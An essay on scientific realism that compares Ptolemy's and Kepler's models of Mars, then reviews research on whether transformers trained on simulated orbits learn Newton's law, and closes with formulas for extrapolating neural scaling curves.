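Ptolemy reports in *The Almagest* that the planets take longer to go from their greatest speed to their average speed than from their average to their least. In his model, Mars must therefore move around its epicycle in the same direction as the deferent turns, which puts it nearest to the Earth at opposition, in the middle of its backward motion. It should then be almost five times closer than at the far side of the epicycle and about 24 times brighter, and Mars is in fact brightest at opposition.

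Díez and colleagues think that Mars's observed path would allow its epicycle to turn in either direction if astronomers ignored the changes of speed. That is true of Jupiter and Saturn, whose deferents turn slowly. But for Mars, an epicycle turning the opposite way could subtract at most 0.18° a day from the deferent's 0.52°, so the planet would never move backwards. Astronomers could therefore determine the direction for Mars from the loops and their timing alone. Either way, Ptolemy could derive the brightness without having used it.

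### Was the prediction novel?

According to a common account, Greek astronomers adopted epicycles partly to explain why planets brighten during their retrograde loops. In the fourth century BC, Eudoxus of Cnidus had modelled the planets with nested spheres centred on the Earth. His model kept each planet at a constant distance, so it could not explain the brightening. If astronomers replaced the spheres for this reason, the brightening was not a novel prediction of the epicycle models, because astronomers chose them to explain it. Carman (2015), in *The planetary increase of brightness during retrograde motion*, argues that the evidence for this account is weaker than historians usually suppose.

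Crupi proposes a test that does not depend on what astronomers were thinking. A fact strongly supports a theory if it follows from the theory together with other observed facts, but not from the theory alone, and is logically independent of those other facts. Mars's brightness passes this test because, given that nearer planets look brighter, it follows from the epicycle together with the changes of speed, and the changes of speed by themselves neither imply it nor rule it out.

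Carman and Díez found another prediction, which Crupi also discusses. If Mars reflects sunlight and can stand opposite the Sun, the lit part of its disc should grow before opposition and shrink afterwards. This prediction is certainly novel, because nobody could have seen the change without a telescope. But it is the same whether the Earth or the Sun is at rest, so it does not support Ptolemy's stationary Earth over a stationary Sun.

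Díez and colleagues also point out that oppositions should differ in brightness. The distances in Ptolemy's model make Mars about 3.3 times brighter at an opposition near the perigee than at one near the apogee. The naked eye can detect a difference that large, but they say it cannot and conclude that Ptolemy cannot have used it. The real difference is nearly a factor of five, because Mars is also closer to the Sun at its nearest oppositions and receives more light. At those oppositions it is about as bright as Jupiter, while at the most distant ones it is fainter than Sirius, the brightest star. An observer could have noticed this within a decade or so, although there is no sign that Ptolemy used it.

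The prediction that Mars is nearest at opposition is weak evidence by itself, because the main alternative was that Mars is farthest away then, and a guess between the two would have been right half the time. The relative distances are much stronger evidence. In Ptolemy's model, Mars at its nearest opposition is 0.547 times as far away as at its most distant opposition, which is unlikely to match the modern figure of 0.549 so closely by luck.

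Ptolemy's failures are evidence too. The same kind of reasoning implies that the Moon's apparent width should nearly double in the course of a month, and it does not. Selective realists can explain the difference, but only with later astronomy, which showed that Mars's epicycle matches the Earth's real orbit and that no real circle matches the crank that moves Ptolemy's Moon in and out.

### What survived from Ptolemy to Kepler

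Selective realism requires that Kepler's theory keep whatever produced Ptolemy's successes. Díez and colleagues looked for such parts in the two models of Mars and found several quantities that are almost the same in both:

| Quantity | In Ptolemy's model | In Kepler's model | Verdict of Díez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rate of 31′ a day | Epicycle's centre on the deferent | Mars round the Sun | Survives |
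| Average rate of 59′ a day | Mars on the epicycle | Earth round the Sun | Same value, different body |
| Ratio of radii, about 0.66 | Epicycle to deferent | Earth's orbit to Mars's orbit | Same value, different bodies |
| Offset, about a tenth of the radius | Earth to the deferent's centre | Sun to the centre of Mars's orbit | Same value, different bodies |

They argue that if a number describes Mars in Ptolemy's model but the Earth in Kepler's, Kepler's theory has not preserved that part of Ptolemy's. The parts it does preserve are not enough to produce Mars's longitudes, so they conclude that Kepler's theory can explain Ptolemy's success without preserving enough of his theory to produce it.

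They imagine a series of astronomers who turn Ptolemy's model into Kepler's one change at a time, to find where the continuity breaks. It breaks when Mars begins to circle the Sun instead of an empty point, and again when the Earth begins to move. Neither change affects any predicted longitude, which gives selective realists a good reply. If astronomers can drop an assumption without changing any prediction, that assumption did not help produce them, so Ptolemy's success never gave astronomers reason to believe that the Earth stands still.

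### The structural realist reply

Structural realists believe that successful theories reveal how things are related, but not what those things are. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré defended this view around 1900, using the survival of Fresnel's equations as his main example.

A structural realist can describe what survived from Ptolemy's model without saying which body moves. The line from the Earth to Mars is the sum of two arrows whose lengths are in the ratio 0.66 to 1. The shorter arrow turns once a year. The longer one turns once in 687 days, unevenly, as if about a displaced point. This description is a weaker part of Ptolemy's theory, as Alai's test requires, and it is enough to predict both the loops and the brightness at opposition. Kepler's theory preserves it to a good approximation. The values that Díez and colleagues assign to different bodies belong to the same arrows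 in both models. Ptolemy had tied the shorter arrow to the Sun's direction as seen from the Earth.

Díez and colleagues answer that the relative positions of the Earth, the Sun and Mars follow from the observations and ordinary geometry. Any later theory that predicts the same observations must keep those positions, so their survival in later theories tests nothing.

This answer fails because a longitude gives a direction without a distance. Ibn al-Shāṭir's model of the Moon has nearly the same longitudes as Ptolemy's but very different distances. Kepler could have matched Ptolemy's longitudes for Mars while changing its relative distances, but he kept those distances almost exactly. The answer would also mean that the epicycle contributed nothing to the prediction of Mars's brightness, because the observed longitudes would already have implied the distances.

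### Ptourier's forces

Díez and colleagues also warn realists against assuming that part of an old theory survives in a new one because the mathematics of one can be translated into the other. They imagine an ancient astronomer called Ptourier who knows modern mathematics and believes that a force in the form of a Fourier series drives each planet. With enough terms, his series would fit the planets' motions to any desired accuracy. A modern astronomer could convert the series into Kepler's orbits and explain why it worked, but nobody would conclude that Kepler had kept Ptourier's forces.

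The warning is sound, but Ptolemy was in a better position than Ptourier. If Ptourier fits only longitudes, he can stretch or shrink the arrow from the Earth to Mars by a different amount each day without changing its direction. If the stretching varies smoothly with the planet's periods, another stack of circles can follow the new path. One such stack keeps Mars at a constant distance, so Mars would never brighten. Ptourier therefore can't infer Mars's brightness from his longitudes. Ptolemy's model had one epicycle, one deferent and a rule that put the deferent's centre halfway between the Earth and the equant, so the numbers he fitted to longitudes also determined the relative distances.

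Carman (2010), in *La refutabilidad del sistema de epiciclos y deferentes de Ptolomeo*, argues that no observation can refute the bare claim that some combination of circles reproduces a planet's motion, because an astronomer can always look for another combination. Carman argues that the system becomes refutable when it includes physical claims, such as that there is no empty space between the spheres.

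The philosopher Kyle Stanford raised a more serious objection to selective realism in 2006. Realists use today's theories to decide both which parts of an old theory were true and which parts produced its success, so the two judgements will agree. This objection only partly applies to Ptolemy. He had proved that an eccentric and an epicycle can give the Sun exactly the same path, so he could have seen that longitudes cannot reveal the order of the arrows. But he had no comparable way to discover that an ellipse and the area law could replace his circle and equant.

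Alai accepts that scientists can never be sure that a weaker hypothesis would not have produced the same predictions. Selective realism is therefore better at explaining Ptolemy's success in hindsight than it would have been at guiding him. At most, an astronomer in AD 150 could have used it to decide to trust the ratios and suspend judgement about which bodies move.

### Did Ptolemy believe in his circles?

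Some philosophers would exclude Ptolemy from this debate because, they argue, he never meant his circles to describe the heavens. This reading owes much to the French physicist and historian Pierre Duhem, who argued in *To Save the Phenomena* (1908) that astronomers traditionally wanted hypotheses that matched observations, whether or not the hypotheses were true. According to Crupi, Duhem concluded that logic supported Andreas Osiander and Cardinal Bellarmine, who treated Copernicus's theory as a calculating device, rather than Kepler and Galileo.

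The historian Geoffrey Lloyd (1978) and the philosopher Alan Musgrave (1991) rejected Duhem's account of Greek astronomy. Díez and colleagues agree with them and cite the *Planetary Hypotheses* as evidence. In that work, Ptolemy packed the planets' spheres together because he held that nature makes nothing without a purpose and that the planets' paths cannot overlap. The packing does not affect the planets' longitudes, so someone who wanted only longitudes would have had no use for it. Ptolemy's use of the Moon's parallax and his defence of his latitude theory in *The Almagest* are also evidence against Duhem's account.

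Lloyd also reinterpreted Duhem's main source, the fifth-century philosopher Proclus, who doubted that epicycles and eccentrics were real. According to the book chapter *Historical Consolation for the Relativist*, Lloyd showed that Proclus doubted them because they conflicted with physical principles he accepted, such as the continuity of the heavenly spheres. Proclus therefore cared whether astronomical hypotheses were physically true.

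The evidence favours Lloyd and Musgrave, though Ptolemy was less sure of some details, such as whether the Sun moves on an eccentric or an equivalent epicycle. The philosopher Michael Gardner observes that people can take some hypotheses in a theory literally and treat others as convenient devices.

Duhem's philosophy was also less sceptical than his historical writing suggests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought a theory's successful novel predictions were a sign that it captured real relations among things, a view close to structural realism.

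The no-miracles argument doesn't depend on what Ptolemy believed. Realists infer that the assumptions needed to derive a successful prediction are true, whatever the theorist thought of them. If Ptolemy had thought that every circle was a fiction, his model would still have given nearly the right relative distances for Mars, and realists would still have had to explain why. His opinion could matter only as evidence of which observations he used, and therefore of which predictions were novel.

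## Neural networks trained to predict orbits

Ptolemy's model of Mars has a handful of numbers with clear geometrical meanings, so historians can compare them one by one with the real orbits. A neural network may have hundreds of millions of parameters, none with a stated meaning, so researchers have to test indirectly whether it has captured the mechanism behind its data. Simulated orbits are useful for this because the researchers know exactly which mechanism produced them.

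### Ten million solar systems

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict positions. A transformer is a type of network that predicts the next item in a sequence from the items before it. Most language models are transformers that predict words.

The researchers simulated ten million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and recorded every body's coordinates at intervals of a week or six months. They left out the planets' pull on one another, so each planet followed an exact Kepler ellipse. The network received the coordinates and the length of the interval, but no velocities, masses or forces.

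The network's predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999. R² is the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for, and 1 is perfect. A high score is easy to get one step ahead, because a planet moves little in a week, so it is more informative to compare the network's error with the error from assuming that the planet stays where it is. The network's typical error was about 78 times smaller one step ahead and about 33 times smaller a hundred steps ahead.

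### The inductive bias probe

Many rules can fit the same limited data. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to pick some of these rules over others when it extrapolates. In Newtonian mechanics, a planet's future motion depends only on its state, which consists of the masses, the relative position and the relative velocity. If the network works from that state, it should quickly learn other quantities that depend on it and treat systems in similar states alike.

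Vafa and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the network, which means continuing its training on a small new task. They made 100 data sets of 100 examples each. In each data set the quantity to predict was a different weighted sum of the components of the state. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on each one and then gave all the copies the same new orbits. For two orbits *x* and *x*′, the probe measures how far apart the answers are on average:

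*d*(*x*, *x*′) = (1/100) Σ (*m*ₖ(*x*) − *m*ₖ(*x*′))²,

where *m*ₖ is the *k*-th copy and the sum runs over all 100. The researchers calculated the same distances for an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state directly. A network that extrapolates from the Newtonian state should find the same pairs of orbits similar as the oracle does.

The network often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

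### Forces from the trained network

The researchers also fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each planet of our solar system, using 1% of the true forces as examples. They scaled the forces so that the largest on each orbit had magnitude 1. The Earth's distance from the Sun hardly changes, so a constant force of magnitude 1 toward the Sun would have been right to within 7% everywhere on the Earth's orbit. The network still predicted the forces poorly.

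In a larger test, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. They then used a program to search for a short formula that matched the network's answers. The correct formula is Newton's law, *F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂/*r*². The program found a different formula for each of five samples of the answers, such as *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), and three of the five did not include the distance. When the program was given an oracle's answers instead, it recovered Newton's law all five times.

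Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructed a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from one fine-tuned network with one set of predictions, so the result is better evidence that no short formula describes those predictions than that the network contains five laws.

This test also required information that the orbits barely contain. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but a light planet's mass has almost no effect on its path. The researchers partly made up for this by including two true forces from every test system in the fine-tuning data. A further experiment addressed this problem better by training a new network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses. The bodies' distances from their common centre of gravity determine the ratio of their masses, and their period determines the total. The search still returned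 a wrong law, *F* ∝ *m*₁e^(−*r*).

### Bins and coordinates

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the failure, starting with how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate, from −50 to 50 AU, into 7,000 bins. They initially represented each bin with a random list of 768 numbers, so neighbouring bins were no more alike than distant ones, and the network had to learn from the data which bins were adjacent.

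The trained network learned this only roughly. The best linear formula for recovering a coordinate from a bin's list reached an R² of 0.86, and positions around a circle came out as four blurred clusters. Liu and colleagues argue that a network with such a poor map cannot work out distances, and therefore gravity. This conclusion is too strong, because the network could hardly have predicted positions so accurately without a usable map in some other form, and they concede that it might have stored one nonlinearly.

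To remedy this, Liu and colleagues entered the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of bins and trained the network to minimize the squared error of its predictions. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that bins worked better. A network generating an orbit has to use each prediction as an input to the next, so small errors build up until the planet falls into the star or flies off. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to make good predictions from slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, plain coordinates beat bins for every amount of training data they tried.

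### Why two positions are enough

The network still did not produce a clear Newtonian force. Liu and colleagues then changed the length of the history it received, because Newton's law needs very little history. The law is second-order, meaning that it specifies a planet's acceleration, the rate at which its velocity changes. If **r**(*t*) is the planet's position relative to the star, *r* its distance and Δ*t* the interval between observations, the next position is approximately

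**r**(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ 2**r**(*t*) − **r**(*t* − Δ*t*) − (*GM*/*r*³) **r**(*t*) Δ*t*².

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at its previous speed. The last term is the star's pull, where *G* is the gravitational constant and *M* is the star's mass.

In the simulations, *GM* was 1 and Δ*t* was 0.2. Suppose a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 is at (1, 0) and was at (0.9801, −0.1987) one step earlier. If it kept moving in a straight line at the same speed, it would next be at (1.0199, 0.1987). Gravity pulls it back by about 0.2² = 0.04, which gives an estimate of (0.9799, 0.1987). The true position is (0.9801, 0.1987).

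The approximation is worse when a planet passes close to the star, but two positions still contain enough information to determine the orbit. Once the star's mass is known, four numbers, two for position and two for velocity, fix an orbit in a plane and the planet's place on it. Two positions a known time apart also supply four numbers.

### Ellipses from long histories, forces from short ones

Liu and colleagues trained networks with different lengths of history and examined them with linear probes. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a network's internal values, fitted to reproduce some chosen quantity. They probed for the gravitational force and for the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse:

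| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Between these lengths, the scores for the force fell steadily as the history grew longer, and the scores for the ellipse rose. Liu and colleagues call the short-history network Newtonian and the long-history network Keplerian. The Keplerian network predicted better. They attribute this to its greater resistance to noise, since a hundred positions determine an ellipse closely even if each is slightly wrong.

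Every simulated orbit was an exact ellipse, so the force rule and the ellipse rule give the same path and could not be distinguished by accuracy. For a similar reason, better planetary longitudes could not distinguish Tycho's system from Copernicus's. Limiting the history led the network to the force rule, because a network given only two positions can't fit an ellipse to a long stretch of the orbit.

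That limit worked because *GM* was the same in every simulation. In Vafa and colleagues' data, the star's mass varied from half to five times the Sun's. Two positions are not enough to determine an unknown mass, so a network would have needed at least three to solve the original task reliably.

Liu and colleagues describe the Keplerian network as only a curve-fitter and speculate that it would fail in situations unlike its training data, but they did not test this. Their description also seems to understate what the network learned. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) contrasts a predictor that draws a smooth curve through dates and angles with one that calculates where the Earth and Mars lie on simple orbits. A network that finds the right ellipse is closer to the second. It has found a compact regularity that holds for every planet in its data, although the regularity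 would not hold if the planets pulled strongly on one another.

### What linear probes can show

A high probe score shows that a quantity can be calculated from the network's internal values, but the network may not use it. For the direction of the force, the score is weaker evidence than it looks. Rearranging the formula for the next position gives the acceleration as

(**r**(*t* + Δ*t*) − 2**r**(*t*) + **r**(*t* − Δ*t*))/Δ*t*².

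If a network holds the last two positions and an accurate prediction of the next, a linear probe can obtain the components of the force by addition and subtraction, even if the network never calculated a force. Liu and colleagues also found the strength of the force, which is harder to explain this way because it is not a linear function of the positions. Their probes scored lower for the ellipse in the same network, which also shows that the probes could not extract every quantity.

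*JEPA-Anything* (September 2026) raises the same difficulty. It reports that a network trained on simulated positions and velocities has internal frequencies that vary as the size of the orbit to the power −1.4991. Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's period to the size of its orbit, gives −1.5. But any network that accurately predicts repeating orbits has to get their periods right, and the periods in the data already follow Kepler's law.

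*Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) shows that a probe for the current state can miss errors in how a model predicts the next one. In a simulated task, a controller had to swing up a pole on a moving cart, using a perfect description of the current state but a noisy rule for predicting the next. Probes for the state kept a perfect score while the controller's performance fell. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider instead recommend letting the network predict several steps ahead on its own, then comparing its internal values with those it forms from the real observations at that later moment. Some trained controllers did well at their tasks but badly on this check.

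Liu and colleagues report only probes of the orbit networks. A more direct test would be to alter the internal values that encode the force or the ellipse and see whether the predicted path changes accordingly.

### Does failure at fine-tuning show that no mechanism is there?

Fine-tuning tests have the opposite weakness, because a network can fail them and still contain useful knowledge. The clearest evidence comes from another experiment by Vafa and colleagues, on the board game Othello. They trained a transformer on lists of moves until its top prediction for the next move was legal 99.9% of the time. They then applied the inductive bias probe, using tasks that assigned a random label to each board position. The trained network scored 0.70 for giving the same answer for the same board, compared with 0.71 for an untrained network, and it was worse at telling different boards apart.

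Yet when the researchers trained both networks to predict which colour had more pieces on the board, the one that had learned the game was right 95.6% of the time and the other 75.4%. The network that had learned the game knew a good deal about the board that the probe did not detect. Vafa and colleagues found that it tended to group boards with the same legal next moves, which is what its original training rewarded. Their probe also tests only for a mechanism that the researcher specifies in advance, so researchers cannot tell from a low score what the network has learned instead.

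*Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on orbits, had similar trouble. It trained transformers of about the same size on 100,000 single-planet systems, then fine-tuned them on 25 true forces per orbit. It scored the direction of the predicted force from −1 to 1, where 1 is exactly right. The ordinary network averaged 0.34, while networks that had also received the true forces during their original training averaged 0.28, so the test did not pick out the networks with the extra training on forces. That extra training may have failed, since these networks also predicted forces poorly before fine-tuning in the case examined. The scores come from a single training run, and the test stars were about a hundred times heavier than any in the training data.

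Christou and colleagues also trained networks to predict angular momentum, a quantity that stays constant when a planet obeys Kepler's area law. Over 128 steps, this cut the average squared error in position from 1.08 to 0.14 AU², but the score for force direction barely rose, to 0.36.

In another test, which needed no fine-tuning, they added a second planet that exerted no pull, so the first planet's true orbit stayed the same. In a network that worked with positions relative to the star, the squared error for the first planet rose from 0.66 to 5.0 AU², about the same as if the network had assumed that the planet had stopped moving. A network that calculated the star's pull on each planet separately would not have been affected. This test also went beyond the training data, in which every star had one planet, but a mechanism should be most useful in such cases.

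### From small networks to large ones

The orbit experiments show that training a network to predict does not reliably produce Newton's law of gravitation, even with ten million examples, but they do not rule out that a network could find it. Lemos and colleagues (2023), cited by Vafa and colleagues, recovered the law from orbital data with a network that had Newton's laws of motion built into its design. Changing the encoding and the length of history was enough to alter what Liu and colleagues found inside a transformer, so results from one design may not carry over to another, whatever its size.

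These networks differ from large language models in training data as well as size. The orbit networks learned only from coordinates, while language models train on text that includes physics textbooks and can apply Newton's law without having discovered it. Vafa and colleagues gave three language models, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a planet's path at 450 moments and the strength of the force at ten of them, and asked them to fill in the rest. Most of their answers were poor. But the researchers did not tell the models that the numbers were forces, so the models first had to recognize that the problem was about gravity. The experiment also covered only five solar systems, and all three models date from 2025.

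## Flexible formulas for neural scaling curves

Vafa and colleagues could compare their network with Newton's law because they had simulated the orbits themselves. Researchers who study scaling curves have no agreed law to compare their formulas with. They choose a formula by how closely it fits small training runs and how well it predicts larger ones.

### The power law and its constants

The usual formula for a scaling curve is

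*y* = *a* + *b*·*x*^(−*c*).

Here *y* is the loss or another measure of error, and *x* is the number of parameters, the amount of data or the amount of computation. The constant *a* is the floor that *y* approaches as *x* grows without limit. For language the floor is above zero, because nobody can always guess the next word. *b* sets the height of the curve above its floor, and *c* sets how fast the curve falls. Each tenfold increase in *x* multiplies the distance to the floor by 10^(−*c*). If *c* is 0.1, a tenfold increase shrinks that distance by about 21%, and halving it takes 1,024 (2¹⁰) times as much *x*.

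Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, trace the use of this formula for neural networks to a 1994 paper. The formula is still the standard choice. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting Scaling Laws*, surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling and found that 45 used a power law.

A power law with a floor can only fall, and it falls more and more slowly. Some real curves behave differently. In double descent, the error falls, rises for a while, and then falls again as the network grows. A network learning to add four-digit numbers hardly improves while it has few examples, and then improves quickly over a narrow range of data sizes. No choice of *a*, *b* and *c* reproduces either shape.

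### Adding breaks

Caballero and colleagues proposed a formula whose slope can change:

*y* = *a* + *b*·*x*^(−*c*₀) · ∏ (1 + (*x*/*d*ᵢ)^(1/*f*ᵢ))^(−*c*ᵢ*f*ᵢ).

The symbol ∏ means that these factors, one for each break, are multiplied together. When *x* is much smaller than *d*ᵢ, the factor is almost exactly 1. When *x* is much larger, the factor is nearly (*x*/*d*ᵢ)^(−*c*ᵢ), so each break adds *c*ᵢ to the exponent, which starts at *c*₀. Therefore *d*ᵢ is the position of the break, *c*ᵢ is the change in slope, and *f*ᵢ sets how gradual the change is, with small values giving a sharp bend. A curve with no breaks has three adjustable parameters, and each break adds three more. Caballero and colleagues took the idea from astrophysicists, who already used formulas of this kind.

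Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log(*y* − *a*) = log *b* − *c*₀ log *x* − Σ *c*ᵢ*f*ᵢ log(1 + (*x*/*d*ᵢ)^(1/*f*ᵢ)).

Each term in the sum bends a straight line at one place. Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that with enough segments such a curve can fit any smooth function of one variable. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) later gave the argument for a version with several inputs. Written in logarithms, the formula is a small neural network with one internal unit per break, and a standard theorem guarantees that such networks can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range.

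This is the counterpart of the Fourier theorem that Hanson applied to epicycles. Outside the range of the data, however, a broken power law continues at its last slope instead of repeating as a Fourier series does.

### The extrapolation tests of 2022

Because the formula is so flexible, Caballero and colleagues relied on extrapolation to support it. They used a public collection of scaling curves assembled by Ibrahim Alabdulmohsin and colleagues. In the image tasks, six networks trained on increasingly large subsets of a huge collection of pictures. Each then learned to classify new pictures, such as birds by species, from 5, 10 or 25 labelled examples of each kind. Caballero and colleagues fitted five formulas to the results for smaller subsets and used them to predict the error for larger ones.

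The broken law was the most accurate formula on 50 of the 72 image tasks, and the next best formula led on ten. The broken law was also the most accurate on 15 of the 20 language tasks, where no other formula led on more than two.

The broken law was sometimes much more accurate than a plain power law. For one network tested on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the plain law was typically off by about 13% and the broken law by 0.7%. But on another collection, Caltech101, the broken law did worse than the plain one in five of six tests with a type of network called an MLP mixer, and its typical errors there were between 15% and 21%.

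Most of these fits needed only one break. To choose the number of breaks, Caballero and colleagues suggest holding out the largest few runs available for fitting, trying different numbers of breaks on the rest, and keeping the number that best predicts the held-out runs. They also suggest that a researcher who cares only about extrapolation can discard the smallest runs if a sharp break lies among them. A fit with one break may therefore describe only part of a curve that has several.

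### A break beyond the data

Suppose that a curve has a floor of zero, a starting slope of 0.1 and a single break at *x* = 10⁶, with *f* = 0.2 and *c*₁ = −0.05. The negative *c*₁ makes the curve flatter after the break. The formula becomes

*y* = *x*^(−0.1) · (1 + (*x*/10⁶)⁵)^(0.01).

A researcher has training runs only up to *x* = 10⁵ and fits a plain power law to them:

| *x* | Plain power law | True curve | Shortfall of the forecast |
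|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁵ | 0.316 | 0.316 | 0.00001% |
| 10⁶ | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.7% |
| 10⁷ | 0.200 | 0.224 | 11% |
| 10⁸ | 0.158 | 0.200 | 21% |

At the edge of the data, the break changes *y* by one part in ten million, far less than the difference between two training runs of the same network. But at *x* = 10⁸, the true value is about 0.200 instead of the forecast 0.158. To reach 0.158, the developer would need *x* = 10¹⁰, a hundred times what the forecast implied. Someone who could measure *y* to within 0.1% would first notice the break at about *x* = 640,000, more than six times the size of the largest run.

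A more flexible formula would not have helped. The researcher could fit the broken law to the same runs, but any sharp break far enough above 10⁵ fits them equally well, whether the curve then flattens, steepens or turns upwards. A gradual break is slightly easier to detect in advance. With *f* = 1 and everything else unchanged, *y* would already be 0.5% above the power law at 10⁵, which very precise measurements might reveal.

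Caballero and colleagues met the same limit in the addition task. The break came at a training set of about 415 sums, and they could extrapolate accurately only if some of the fitted runs had used at least 720. Each point was already an average over more than a thousand networks. To test whether noise was the cause, they generated perfect data from the fitted formula, and they still needed points from about 415 upwards. Repeating the smaller runs more often would therefore not have revealed the break, just as more longitudes at opposition would not have shown Kepler that the centre of his circle was in the wrong place.

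### Formulas with several inputs

Developers usually increase a network's size and its training data together, so a formula with a single input has limited use for them. Caballero and colleagues' 2026 unified law takes several inputs at once, including network size, the amount of data, the number of training steps and settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the parameters. It combines broken power laws with separate parts for overfitting, for settings that do harm when too large, and for cases where one input limits performance however much the others grow.

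The unified law extrapolated best on 14 of 23 image tasks (60.87%) and 8 of 9 language tasks (88.89%). It was compared with two published formulas and three simplified versions of the unified law. Neither published formula was best on any task, but both were designed for language model loss. One of them was off by more than 20% on every image task.

The comparison with the simplified versions is more informative because all three, given enough breaks, can approximate exactly the same curves as the full law. On language models with three varying inputs, their typical errors were 2.0%, 2.0% and 1.5%, while the full law's was 0.8%. Flexibility cannot explain this difference, since all four are equally flexible. The full law restricts how its terms can combine, much as Ptolemy's equant tied the size of Mars's small correcting circle to the displacement of the deferent.

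The restrictions did not solve the problem of distant breaks. In one experiment, networks had to learn to tell whether four hidden positions in a 40-digit string contained an even or odd number of ones. The networks showed no progress for the first few hundred steps and then improved. Caballero and colleagues could predict the improvement only from runs close enough to the break.

Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, used no breaks. They started from the Chinchilla law, a well-known formula for language models that adds one power law for network size and one for data to a floor. The Chinchilla law gives an infinite loss when there is no data, and it cannot describe a network that gets worse because it is too large for its data. Their replacement is

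*L* = *E* + (*L*₀ − *E*) · *h*/(1 + *h*), with *h* = *a*/*N*^α + *b*/*T*^β + *c*·*N*^γ/*D*^δ.

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *T* the number of examples seen during training, counting repeats, and *D* the number of different examples. The three terms of *h* stand for a network that is too small, too little training, and a network that is too large for its data. *E* is the floor on the loss. *L*₀ is the loss of a network that has learned nothing, which researchers can calculate in advance. If such a network assigns equal probability to *K* possible answers, *L*₀ is the natural logarithm of *K*. When *h* is small, the formula is nearly a sum of power laws, and when *h* is large, the loss levels off at *L*₀. Fitting determines the other eight constants.

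### Grouped hold-outs and repeated fits

Bryant and Liu tested this formula and five alternatives on nine collections of training runs. They produced four themselves by training networks to read handwritten digits, classify photographs, predict fluid flow or write simple stories. The other five were published collections of language-model runs.

For each collection, they held out about 10% of the runs, in one test those with the most compute and in another those with the most distinct data. They split the runs by group so that the same amount of data never appeared in both the held-out and fitted runs. They then drew 200 random samples with replacement from the fitted runs, refitted every formula to each sample and compared the errors on the held-out runs.

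This gave 18 comparisons, and their formula had the lowest median error in 16. In those 16, the best rival's error was typically 1.5 times as large. Their formula lost most clearly on the story-writing networks, where it was off by about 18% for the largest runs and the best rival by about 8%.

Bryant and Liu also report how often their formula beat each rival over the 200 refits, and they treat even a rate of 62% as statistically significant. That overstates the evidence, because all 200 refits use the same training runs and the same held-out runs, and a researcher could make any small, steady lead "significant" by refitting more often. A win rate measures how much the ranking depends on which runs went into the fit, not how often the formula would win on a new collection. There are only nine cases for estimating the latter. Tycho's comparisons on neighbouring nights had a similar weakness.

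They rightly gave little weight to how closely their formula, with its extra parameters, matched the data used to fit it. On the published language-model collections, a simpler version with one exponent in place of γ and δ extrapolated better than the full formula.

Bryant and Liu fitted the broken law of 2022 with two breaks but only one input, so it could not follow losses that depend on both network size and data. On the runs that used the most compute in the largest language collection, it was off by about 10%, compared with 0.5% for their own formula. Even when they fitted it to all the runs in that collection, it was off by 6%, while the much simpler Chinchilla law was off by 0.9%. These errors are therefore little evidence for or against including breaks. Bryant and Liu did not test the unified law.

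### A penalty for parameters

*Broken neural scaling laws in materials science* (Großmann, Grunert and Runge, 2026) used a formula with a break, but did not set out to promote a new one. The researchers trained networks to predict how a metal responds to light, given its crystal structure. Their seven training sets doubled in size from 2,500 to 160,000 materials, and they averaged the loss over three training runs at each size.

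They fitted two power laws, one with a floor and one without, and two simple broken laws. To choose between them, they used a version of Akaike's criterion for small samples, which charges more for each parameter when there are few data points. With seven points, the total charge is 7 for two parameters, 14 for three and 28 for four, and the lowest score wins. The full broken law of 2022 has six parameters with one break, and for seven points the criterion would then require a division by zero. Großmann and colleagues used a shorter form with three:

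*L* = (*D*_c/*D*)^(α₂) · (1 + *D*_c/*D*)^(α₁−α₂),

where *D* is the number of materials, *D*_c the position of the break, and α₁ and α₂ the slopes before and after it.

This form scored best for the amount of data in all three networks they tested. The slope rose from 0.15–0.18 before the break to 0.38–0.42 after it, and the break fell between 27,000 and 52,000 materials. For network size, an ordinary power law with a floor scored best, and making networks larger than about five million parameters helped little.

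Here the curve became steeper after the break, so extrapolating from the points before it would have overestimated the loss. For one of the networks, the fitted loss falls from 1.56 at 2,500 materials to 1.06 at 20,000. A straight line through those two points on logarithmic axes gives a loss of 0.72 at 160,000, but the fitted curve gives 0.58.

The position of the break is less certain than the change of slope. The three-parameter formula has no separate constant for the height of the curve, so *D*_c sets both the height and where the slope changes. If Großmann and colleagues had measured the loss in different units, the fit would have put the break somewhere else. The steeper slope also rests on only two or three data sets, and the researchers did not hold out larger ones to test it. When they varied network size and data together, networks with about a million parameters followed a single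 power law, and the break appeared only in larger networks.

### Predictors without a fixed formula

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, replaced fixed formulas with a network of about 20 million parameters that forecasts how a language model's accuracy on 66 tests will change as its training continues. The network receives the model's accuracies so far, the amount of computing between measurements, and the probabilities the model assigned to the actual words of a sample text. They trained it on public records of models with 90 million to one billion parameters.

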